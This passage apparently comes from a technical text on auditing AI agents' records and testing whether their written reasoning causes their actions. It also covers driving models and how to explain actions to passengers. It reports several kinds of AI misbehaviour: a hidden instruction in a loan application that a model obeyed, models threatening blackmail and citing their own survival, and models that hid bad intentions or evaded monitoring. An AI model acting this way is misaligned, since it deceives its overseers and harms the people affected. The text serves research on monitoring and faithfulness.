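| Logging software | The event passed through the logger | Whether other events bypassed it |

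Completeness needs a standard outside the log. Brömme measures it as

*C* = *M*/*N*,

where *N* is the number of events that the rules require the agent to record and *M* is the number of those that have a valid entry. If every refund requires a lookup, a check of the rules, an approval and a payment, a log without the approval has *C* = 3/4. Someone who took *N* from the log itself would count three expected events, find all three and calculate *C* = 1. Even a true value of 1 covers only the events that the rules mention.

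Arslan's loan test produced false records. One application asked for 40,000 euros and contained a hidden instruction to enter 4,000, which the model obeyed. When Arslan replaced the model's credit decision with a program that approved everything, Janus compared 4,000 with the limit of 5,000 and paid. The log was complete and unaltered, and an audit of the decision would have confirmed that 4,000 is below 5,000. An auditor could find the error only by comparing the recorded amount with the application. The record should therefore keep the original text, or a hash and a link to it, and mark the passage where the agent found each figure.

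## Testing whether the recorded reasons produced the action

Checking the evidence before an action, as in the self-audits of Yuan and colleagues, can show that a record's premises are well supported, but not whether the agent chose the action because of them. To test that, engineers have to change a recorded reason and let the agent decide again.

### Faithful, true and plausible records

A record is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the action. It is true if its premises are correct, and plausible if it convinces a reader.

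In the collision on the icy road, the premise "the road is dry" was false, but the record was faithful if the car used that premise to choose its braking rate. Suppose instead that a software fault makes the car brake every ten minutes, and it happens to do so when an object is 40 m ahead. The software records the object, the distance and the speed as the reasons for braking. Every premise is true and most readers would accept the account, but the record is unfaithful because the car would have braked on an empty road too.

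People also give plausible reasons that had little to do with what they did. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they report causes that seem reasonable.

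### Changing a reason and letting the agent continue

The main test has four steps:

1. Run the agent in a simulation, or from a saved copy of the situation, until it has written its record.
2. Replace one entry with a different one that should change the action according to the record's own links.
3. Delete everything that follows the entry, and let the agent write the rest and choose an action.
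4. Compare the new action with the original one.

A tester can work out the expected results from the record. The braking car needs 30 m to stop and has 40 m. Changing the recorded distance to 35 m should make no difference, because the car still has enough room to stop. At 400 m, the car should not brake yet. If it does, something other than the recorded distance is controlling the brakes, perhaps the raw lidar signal. At 20 m, only 14 m remain after the brakes' delay, so the car should brake at more than 12²/(2 × 14) ≈ 5.1 m/s². If it released the brakes instead, the distance would be influencing the action, but not in the way the record describes.

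A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may act differently on a second run even if nothing has changed. The tester therefore needs many runs with the original record and many with the edited one. Runs with a harmless edit are useful too, because any interruption may affect what the agent does.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, writes the edit as

do(*s*ₖ = *s*′ₖ),

where *s*ₖ is the original step *k* and *s*′ₖ is its replacement. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation and means that someone sets the value, as opposed to observing it. In ordinary drives, a recorded distance of 400 m usually goes with an empty road and no braking, even if the brakes never use the record. Setting the recorded distance to 400 m while the object stays 40 m away separates the record's influence from the object's.

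### What Project Ariadne's score measures

Khanzadeh tested an agent based on GPT-4o, which wrote out its reasoning before answering questions. The test reversed the first step of the reasoning and had the agent continue from there. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity *S*(*a*, *a*\*) between the original answer *a* and the new answer *a*\* on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

φ = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*).

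A score near 0 means the answer kept its meaning. Khanzadeh counts a violation if the edit was strong enough that the answer should have changed, but the similarity still exceeds a threshold.

| Type of question | Average score φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one science question, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, but its final answer had a similarity of 0.97 to its original answer. Mathematical answers changed more often, probably because a model can recall a well-known fact but has to work out an unfamiliar sum.

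The score measures how much one edit changes the final answer, which differs somewhat from faithfulness. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to what it already knew. An agent that openly corrects the planted error scores as low as one that ignores its reasoning, even though the correction may be what produced its answer.

The results are also hard to weigh because the paper gives its sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 audits in another. The rates in the table can't come from 30 audits, because rates of 92%, 96% and 20% require groups of at least 12, 23 and 5 answers, or 40 in total.

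The tester should compare the exact tool, target and arguments of the agent's actions. "Refund C1" and "refund C2" are worded similarly but refer to different charges.

### Swapping the whole line of reasoning

In *Computation, Not Memory* (October 2026), Mouseli and Moayedi replaced all of an agent's reasoning at once. They gave language models a small file system and told them to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. The model reasoned about each history separately, then had to act on each with the reasoning it had written for the other.

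| History | Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B moved the file | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | None | 18 of 114 | 31 of 104 |
| Locked | None | 4 of 114 | 9 of 104 |
| Unlocked | Its own | 45 of 114 | 41 of 104 |
| Locked | Its own | 0 of 114 | 0 of 104 |
| Locked | Written for the unlocked version | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |

When given the wrong reasoning, both models moved locked files, even though the history still contained the correct lock. They had never moved those files when using their own reasoning. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same affected the move in at most two pairs. In this task, the reasoning clearly influenced the action.

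The content of the reasoning mattered as well as its presence. On another set of saved histories, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file with no reasoning, 47% with a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6% with its own reasoning.

When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences about the lock in a finished line of reasoning, the edit had almost no effect, changing the move in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the old conclusion and plan, which were still in the rest of the text. A tester who changed "40 m" to "400 m" in the car's record but left "therefore brake" in place could likewise wrongly conclude that the distance didn't matter. This is why the third step of the test deletes the later entries.

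The two models differed when the lock changed once after the start and they had to work out its current state. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the other version's reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the counts were 7 and 12 of 303. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file even when it was unlocked, so the swap had little to change, and the small difference doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning. Both models are small and come from the same developer, which limits how far the results apply to other agents.

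In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence in a different model and task. gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a grid with a key and a locked door. In 396 cases, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, then made the model choose a direction immediately. On average, it assigned a probability of 60–67% to the direction that matched the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% to the one it had originally chosen for that prompt.

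They also interrupted ordinary reasoning at many points to see which direction the model would choose if it had to stop there. The preferred direction typically settled about halfway through the text. In all but one of 753 decisions where the text explicitly stated a choice, the preference had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. An agent that fills in its record at the end of its reasoning may therefore be writing down reasons for a choice it has already made. The tester should also edit the text that comes before the record to find out what led to the choice.

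Changing the text can change which action a model prefers, even when the model already strongly favors one. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the model's preference in 62.5% of cases where it had given its eventual action a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases across all levels of confidence. Editing the model's activations directly had much less effect than editing its text.

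### Requiring a consistent account

A changed answer shows influence, but the text around it may still make no sense. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, therefore set two conditions for faithfulness. Stance consistency means that the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, unless the model identifies the reason for a change. Causal influence means that planting different reasoning changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer. If *o* is the original output and *o*′ the output after the edit, then

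faithfulness = χ(*o*) × χ(*o*′) × κ(*o*, *o*′),

where χ is 1 for a consistent output and κ is 1 if the planted reasoning had an influence. If any of the three values is 0, the model fails on that problem.

The benchmark contains 7,186 problems in seven areas. For each problem, the model's reasoning begins with a believable but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues counted only cases where this argument contradicted the model's original position, because there is nothing to test when the two agree.

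Twelve openly available models were faithful in about half of these cases, with rates ranging from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models were not always more faithful. The rate rose from 42% for Qwen3-8B to 73% for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 32% for gpt-oss-20b to 28% for gpt-oss-120b.

The most common failure was an inconsistent output after the edit. For example, a model might accept a planted mistake in a calculation and then give the correct answer without mentioning the mistake. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. A silent correction is useful to someone who only wants the answer, but the written steps don't lead to that answer.

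RFEval's coherence requirement explains an apparent conflict with Project Ariadne, where mathematics had the fewest violations. On RFEval, mathematics and programming had the lowest faithfulness rates, at 28% and 24%, compared with 70% for legal decisions. Project Ariadne gives credit for any change in the answer, while RFEval also requires the text to remain coherent. That is harder when a problem has one correct answer and the model must repair a wrong step to reach it.

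Read literally, the condition for influence fails a model that notices the planted error, explains what is wrong and returns to its original conclusion. But if someone changed the recorded distance to 400 m and the car reported that its lidar measured 40 m, engineers would want it to brake. A fair test would count explicit corrections separately from cases where the model follows the error and cases where it ignores the error without comment.

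An agent that completes nearly all its tasks could still keep misleading records, so measuring its accuracy is no substitute for testing whether its recorded reasons produced its actions. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31).

Many providers of commercial models prevent customers from editing the model's own reasoning, so customers may be unable to run the test on it. They can usually run the test by editing a separate record that their own software stores, provided the agent reads that record before acting.

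### Reasoning in driving models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and text into movements for a robot or vehicle. Some write out their reasoning first. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call this reasoning functional if it improves the movement and faithful if it reflects how the model chose it. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, so a shorter stopping distance or a smoother turn doesn't show that the model's account is correct.

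A study compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. One version had received extra training through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. A person judged whether each version's reasoning matched the scene, and the researchers compared the planned paths with those of expert drivers. The extra training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This makes a close connection between the reasoning and the path less likely, although the study didn't test what would happen if someone edited the reasoning.

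The study then breaks a driving decision into stages: the camera observation, a scene description, a justification, a general manoeuvre and a precise path. A checker tests whether each stage follows from the one before it and whether the path also fits the justification. If the description mentions a fallen tree and the justification is that a lane is open, the path should not lead straight into the tree.

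Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model would pass all of these checks, assuming the checker makes no mistakes. But an unfaithful model could also pass them by choosing a path directly from the image, then writing a description and justification that fit. The checks can help reject a bad record, but only an intervention can show whether the text influenced the path.

### Causes that never appear in the record

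An agent may follow its written reasons even though something unstated determined what it wrote. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Thought Branches* with multiple-choice questions, adding a hint to the prompt that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint made the model more likely to choose that answer and, for each question, one line of reasoning that reached it without mentioning the hint.

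They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model progressively longer portions of this reasoning. After each portion, the model finished the answer 100 times. It chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence accounted for the whole effect. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. Across all outputs, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with the hint than without it.

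Editing that reasoning could change the answer, so the reasoning would pass a test of influence, but a reader would still not know about the professor. The same problem can occur when an agent screens job applications. Macar and colleagues found that candidates' names influenced which considerations a model wrote about, and that these differences helped explain biases in its decisions. If an agent writes "overqualified" and this leads it to reject a candidate, changing that entry may change the decision, but it would not reveal the name's role in producing the entry.

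The tester also needs to change inputs that the record omits. For example, the tester can change only the candidate's name in a job application. If the decision or the recorded reasons then change consistently over many runs, the name has an effect and the record is incomplete. This method works only for inputs that somebody thinks to change.

### Unnatural edits and returning reasons

An edit may have little effect on a model's actions because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where models threatened to expose private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubts, ethical concerns or other options, some written by people and others taken from different texts. Most of these had little effect on whether the models made the threats. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects,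 in some cases stopping the threats completely.

To make a natural edit, the tester can have the model generate many continuations from just before the entry and choose one with the required meaning. A small effect from a handwritten edit is not enough to dismiss the original reason. However, the simple sentences that Okcu and colleagues inserted had large effects in the grid, so how much natural wording matters probably depends on the task and how directly the sentence recommends an action.

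A reason can also come back after someone removes it. If someone deletes "an object stands 40 m ahead" from the car's record but the agent can still read the lidar data, the agent may write the premise again before deciding. Macar and colleagues repeatedly regenerated the text until an idea no longer appeared anywhere in it, then compared the outcomes.

The study applied this method to four models in a blackmail scenario. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stopped reappearing after being removed about one to four times, and removing them hardly affected the final decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. A record that cited survival as the reason would have been plausible, but these results give little evidence that it would have been faithful. They don't rule out an unstated concern with survival, because removing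 a sentence about it leaves the rest of the prompt and the model's internal computations in place.

### When two reasons are each enough

Removing a reason may change nothing because another reason is enough on its own. Suppose the lidar and the camera both detect the object in front of the braking car, and either detection alone would make the car brake. The car still brakes when only one sensor is removed, so testing one sensor at a time would suggest that neither matters.

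The table compares this car with one that uses only the lidar and one that ignores both sensors and brakes for some other reason.

| Detections the car receives | Uses either sensor | Uses only the lidar | Ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Lidar only | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Camera only | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes |

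Only the last row distinguishes the car that uses either sensor from the car that ignores both. The third row identifies the car that uses only the lidar. Its record would be unfaithful if it listed the camera as sufficient.

A tester can use de Kleer-style assumption sets to decide what to remove. If {lidar} and {camera} each support the premise that an object is ahead, the tester must remove at least one assumption from every set before expecting the premise to lose its support. Testing every combination is practical when there are only a few sources, but when there are many, the tester has to select the combinations that matter most.

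Language-model agents can also have redundant reasons for an action. An agent might refuse a payment because it exceeds a limit and because the invoice is a duplicate. Deleting one reason should leave the refusal unchanged. Before concluding that the deleted reason had no influence, the tester should repeat the experiment in a case where the other reason doesn't apply, using either an invoice that isn't a duplicate or an amount below the limit.

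### Training an agent to be faithful

One remedy is to reward the agent for reasons that agree with its action. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with rewards for an accurate path and for passing the checks between stages. A smaller model, Pinocchio, ran these checks during training. The table shows results from about 20,000 scenes in Germany that the driving model had not been trained on. Path error is the average displacement from an expert driver's path.

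| Training | Consistent overall | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for the path alone | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning that agrees with an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Reward for the path and for Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Adding Pinocchio's checks raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding the path alone, but it also raised path error by about 4%. The increase in error is modest, although even a small loss of accuracy could matter near a pedestrian.

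The gain in consistency may be somewhat inflated because Foutter and colleagues trained Pinocchio on judgements by Gemini 3.1 Pro and also used Gemini to evaluate the driving model. Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87–95% of the checks in a small sample, but the driving model could still have learned to exploit mistakes that Pinocchio picked up from Gemini.

The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road images. The model trained with Pinocchio got both its reasoning and its path right in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. This difference, about five scenes versus three, is weak evidence that training for consistency makes a car safer in rare situations. In one example, a model trained only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up.

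Rewards can also weaken the connection between reasons and actions. Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that rewarding a correct answer and the right format does little to encourage coherent reasoning. Rewarding acceptable reasoning carries a different risk. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalized for bad intentions learned to hide them and continued to misbehave.

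The trend at OpenAI gives further reason for caution. In September 2026, the company reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases this largely on tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and also reports that the model was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

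Monitorability is how well a reader can detect particular behaviour from the reasoning. It differs from faithfulness because a text can influence an action while leaving out what a monitor needs to know. Both may depend on how developers train the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training methods, data or scale could make reasoning harder to monitor. Developers should therefore repeat faithfulness tests after each major change to a model, even if its accuracy has improved.

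The Russian business outlet Инк reports that OpenAI found a smaller model with long reasoning could sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to check but used more computation. A company that pays for the extra computation to make its model easier to check still has to test whether the longer written reasoning influences the action.

### Letting only the record determine the action

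The alternative is to divide the agent into two components. The first reads the evidence and writes the record, and the second chooses the action from that record alone. If the second component has no access to the camera, the conversation or the first component's activations, it can't use a reason that is missing from the record.

Foutter and colleagues use a strict form of this arrangement to define a fully faithful driving model:

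*P*(*z*, *a* | *o*) = *P*(*z*₁ | *o*) × *P*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × *P*(*z*₃ | *z*₂) × *P*(*a* | *z*₃).

Here *o* is the observation, *z*₁ the scene description, *z*₂ the justification, *z*₃ the general manoeuvre and *a* the path. Each stage depends only on the one before it. Replacing the manoeuvre "keep lane" with "turn right" must therefore produce a path that turns right, even if the camera shows a straight road.

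The formula also shows that if *z*₃ contains only "slow down" and "keep lane", the component that draws the path has no information about how far away the obstacle is or where the road bends. Foutter and colleagues' model avoids this problem by letting the path depend on the observation as well as the text, but the model can then produce a path without relying on the text. A practical record-only design would pass on the complete record, including distances, speeds and the shape of the lane.

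For the braking car, the second component could be a short program that calculates the stopping distance from the recorded premises. But if a ball rolled into the road and the record had no field for it, the program couldn't slow the car for a child who might follow. Adding fields would reduce this risk but require more sensor processing and lengthen the delay.

Accurate premises alone may not be enough for a language-model agent to act well. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their models a correct table of every file's location and lock just before the command. Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 6% when it had its own reasoning. Their models could also see the history, so this did not test a record-only agent, but the result suggests that the component choosing the action needs clear rules for using the premises. Ordinary code can supply such rules for refunds and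 file moves, but they are much harder to write for open-ended work such as negotiating a contract.

The division also leaves the writer's motives untested. Suppose a language model wants to refund a customer because she is angry, and writes "C2 duplicates C1" to make the payment program release the money. The entry causes the refund, but the model wrote it because of the customer's anger. Checking the two charges would reveal a false claim. If the charges really were duplicates, the record would be true and would fully determine the payment, but it would still omit why the model had looked for a duplicate.

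## Explaining an intended action to people from its record

The complete braking record has sixteen entries, but a passenger who asks why the car is slowing down wants one sentence. Even if every entry is true and faithful, a program has to choose among them. It can first identify the question, then select the entries that answer it, and finally word them for the person who asked.

### Four questions about one action

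In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2024) gave people a list of reasons someone might want an explanation from a self-driving car. The person might want to know what the car would do next, why it hadn't made some other decision, or what it would have done if something had been different. They might also want to confirm that they understood the car, or to learn what they had missed when it surprised them. Confirmation and surprise usually lead to the question "why this?", so four kinds of question cover the list.

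| Question | Entries that answer it | Answer for a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the car braking? | Goal, intended action, premise about the object | "To stop before an object in our lane." |
| Why not brake harder? | Expected outcome, reason for rejecting harder braking | "Gentle braking is enough, and the van behind could have hit us." |
| What if the object had been 25 m away? | Premises and stopping formula, with the new distance | "Braking this gently would not have been enough." |
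| What will the car do next? | Expected outcome, reopening condition | "It should stop about 10 m short. If the road is slippery, it will reconsider." |

The decision depends on the car's speed and brake delay, but the answer to "why this" leaves them out because the car has both throughout the journey. The object makes this moment different, and the passenger may not have noticed it. If the passenger can see the object and wonders why the car is braking so early, the stopping distance of 30 m is a better answer.

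The object is a reason for both the chosen braking and harder braking, so the program needs the entry that rejects harder braking to explain why the car didn't brake harder. If the passenger asks why the car didn't steer round the object, the record has no entry rejecting that option, because the car never considered it. The program should say so rather than make up an objection to steering afterwards.

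Some "what if" questions need only arithmetic. If the object were 25 m away, the car would have 19 m left after the brakes' delay and would have to brake at 12²/(2 × 19) ≈ 3.8 m/s². The van would then have 15 + 19 = 34 m and need 30 m, so it would stop in time too. But the car compared only 3 and 8 m/s², and the record doesn't show whether its planner would have proposed a rate in between. Somebody would have to run the planner again with the new distance to find out.

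The van is a reason against braking harder, but the car would have braked gently even without the van. A program that treated "why not brake harder?" and "what if the van hadn't been there?" as the same question would answer one of them incorrectly.

The record covers the journey only until the car stops, so a passenger who asks "what next" can't learn from it how the car will get past the object.

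### Wording the answer for the listener

In *Explain It for Safety*, Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues define an explanation as information that makes something understandable to a particular group for a particular purpose. The designer therefore has to choose the audience, the purpose, the content and the means of delivery, such as a voice or a message to another vehicle. A passenger who wants reassurance needs to be told only about the object, while an engineer looking for a fault needs the lidar return, the calculation and the version of the tyre rule.

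Shortening an answer can make an assumption sound like a fact. "The road is dry, so we will stop in time" is easy to follow, but it states as fact something the car has only assumed. "We should stop in time unless the road is slippery" is hardly longer and makes clear that stopping in time depends on the road's condition.

### What people rate as a good explanation

Gyevnar and colleagues ran two studies on how people explain driving and which explanations they prefer. In the first, 54 people each watched seven short animations of a blue car in traffic, from a set of 14. In one, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. The participants responded to four prompts about each animation:

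- Descriptive: describe what the car did.
- Teleological (about purpose): explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal.
- Mechanistic: explain how the situation influenced it.
- Counterfactual: describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 382 other people and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. The remaining 356 each watched one animation and rated 13 of the explanations, not including the purely descriptive ones. The researchers measured quality mainly by averaging the ratings, from 1 to 5, of how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation was.

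Explanations written for the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, by an estimated 0.09 and 0.10, with 95% confidence intervals that began at 0.05. How much raters thought an explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions mattered more than the prompt, and was the best predictor of both quality and trust. For the scene with the pedestrians, an explanation that cited traffic laws and the pedestrians' safety scored 4.8, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

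The first group of participants had explained the actions of either "a car" or "a self-driving car", which made no detectable difference to the ratings. People also mentioned purpose unprompted, in 38% of the purely descriptive answers. A program that composes explanations from a record should therefore use the goal field, unless the goal is obvious. It can also combine types of explanation, as 73% of the rated explanations did. For example, "Braking for an object ahead, so that we stop before we reach it" gives both a cause and a purpose.

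The result counts only against counterfactuals that change the scene, because the prompt asked for that kind. For the braking car, an example would be "if the lane had been clear, the car would not have braked". A counterfactual can also change the action, as in "if the car had not braked, it would have hit the object". This gives the purpose of braking, and the record already contains it as the reason for rejecting "keep going". Gyevnar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a much simpler system, which judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Users of that system found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than mechanistic ones.

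Longer explanations also received higher ratings, which should make a designer cautious. The raters judged how good an explanation seemed but did not have to use it to make a decision. In the preprint of the study, Gyevnar and colleagues left open whether explanations about purpose help people predict what a vehicle will do.

### Questioning a simulator before answering

When a "what if" question goes beyond the record, a program can simulate the alternative. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, in which a language model queries a driving simulator before it writes an explanation. The model can add a vehicle, remove one, make one perform a different manoeuvre starting at a given moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

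Suppose a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. AXIS gives the model a text description of the scene, and the model picks a query that alters the scene. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the vehicles' movements, along with scores such as the time vehicle 0 took to reach its goal. The model then drafts an explanation and picks another query, repeating this for up to ten rounds before it writes a final version. In this scene, one model removed vehicle 1, which had been merging into vehicle 0's path, and found that vehicle 0 no longer needed to avoid anything.

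For the braking car, a program would need a separate query for each of the two questions about the van. It would remove the van in one query, and in the other it would keep the van and force the car to brake at 8 m/s².

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations in place of people. It compared each explanation with an expert's, gave it a preference rating, and used it to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table shows the results for a model alone, then for the same model with AXIS.

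| Language model | Correctness (1–5) | Preference (1–5) | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

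Correctness rose for all five models, so questioning the simulator probably helps. The size of the gain is uncertain because most of the percentages have a standard error of about 10 points. The researchers also reported the AXIS explanation from whichever round the judge had scored highest, an advantage the plain models seem not to have had. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the next actions, so some of the explanations were no help.

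Preference and correctness moved in opposite directions for three of the models. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out raw data such as exact timings. People may not want that data, so their ratings could be quite different.

AXIS composes its explanations after the event. The simulator shows how a vehicle behaves when the scene changes, but not which premises the vehicle relied on, and its results are only as accurate as its model of the other drivers. A designer can use the simulator to test a recorded claim, such as "the van would have hit us", and to answer questions the record doesn't cover.

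### Before, during or after the action

Because the agent writes the record before it acts, a program can prepare the likely answers at the same time, but people may not have time to hear them. At an ordinary speaking rate, "Braking, there is an object in our lane" takes about 3 s to say, and the car would reach the object in 3.3 s if it kept its speed, so it has to brake before explaining. A prepared phrase such as "Braking, object ahead" takes about a second and can start while the brakes are still responding. Longer answers can wait until the car has stopped.

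An explanation given before an action is most useful when someone can still change the outcome. Schwammberger and colleagues describe a car that meets a sudden obstacle and can hit it, swerve towards an oncoming car or drive off the road. The oncoming car could make room, but its software has classified the edge of its lane as slippery and has no reason to move over. An explanation of the emergency could give it one. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, but the braking scene shows how it might work. If the van were automated and received a message at the moment of decision, so that both vehicles' brakes took hold together, it would need 12 m to stop. It would have 24 m if the car braked at 8 m/s², which would remove the main objection to emergency braking.

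A warning alone would be enough to make the van brake. The reason becomes useful if the van could overtake the car instead, because "object in the lane" also indicates to the van's software that overtaking could be dangerous.

Messages given during the action compete with the road for the driver's attention. In 2015, Koo and colleagues varied whether a simulated car told drivers what it was doing, why, or both. According to *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), people drove more safely when they received both kinds of information but preferred the reason alone, so a designer who relied only on their preferences would have chosen the less safe message.

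After the action, there is time for detail and follow-up questions, but everyone knows how things turned out. The program should still answer from the premises the car held when it decided. If wheel-speed readings later show that there was ice, the correct explanation for why the car braked gently is still that it assumed the road was dry.

### When the car gives the wrong reason

Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when a car drives correctly but explains itself badly. They showed simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds to 232 people in the United States, whose average age was 24. Each person watched nine drives in three versions, which differed only in the explanation the car spoke and displayed at the moment it acted.

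In one drive, the car slowed for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another explanation gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, the car announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist, so both the action and the reason were wrong. The researchers analyzed 24 drives after dropping three in which the car drove imperfectly.

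| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car and not take over | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

A wrong reason lowered people's ratings on all four measures, and announcing a wrong action as well lowered them further, but by less. When both were wrong, people's confidence in the car's driving was about 0.45 points lower if the announced action would have caused an accident than if it would have been harmless.

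Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell even though the driving never changed. The drop seems fairly sensible, because a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified her, and next time the mistake could affect what it does. Each person also saw all three versions of the same drive, which made the errors easier to notice than they would be on a real journey.

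A program can avoid some of these errors by stating only what the record supports. If the lidar has detected something in the lane and the classifier can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist, "someone is crossing the road" is true in both cases and still explains the braking.

### Having to answer for a machine's decision

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that someone who approves a machine's recommendation often can't be responsible for the decision without knowing the machine's reasons.

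They argue that when a high-stakes decision wrongs somebody, there should be a person whom it is fair to blame. People take more care when they could be blamed, and the victim can reasonably want somebody to admit the wrong. It often isn't fair to blame the system's developers, because many people contribute to a system, perhaps none of them could have foreseen the particular error, and even the best possible system makes some errors. So in many cases a person should make the final decision.

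That person is responsible only if they are able to know what they are doing under the description that matters. Suppose someone flips a light switch and, because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes a neighbour. They are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, a manager who follows a biased recommendation knows that he is rejecting an applicant, but may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her.

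A person who has to act on an unexplained recommendation is in a worse position when they disagree with it. Baum and colleagues imagine a manager, Herbert, who has gone through the applications himself and put April among the top three for good but inconclusive reasons. A hiring program with a reputation for reliability leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the program's reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice to follow or reject the recommendation would be arbitrary.

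One objection is that people and programs usually agree. Baum and colleagues reply that a recommendation that never changes anyone's mind is pointless, so the disagreements are what matter. They concede that Herbert could sometimes rely on the program's past performance. But it is hard to establish whether Herbert or the program has chosen better applicants, and their records may be equally good.

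Herbert may dispute the program's facts, such as how much experience April has, or the conclusion it draws from them. A shop employee who has to approve the refund of charge C2 may disagree with the agent in the same two ways. If the agent's record cites one order and the employee remembers two, the customer's order list will settle the matter. If the employee accepts the record of orders but doubts that two equal charges on one day indicate a mistake, the employee needs to see the general rule the agent used. Both the order list and the rule are available in a record that gives evidence for each premise and links the premises to the action.

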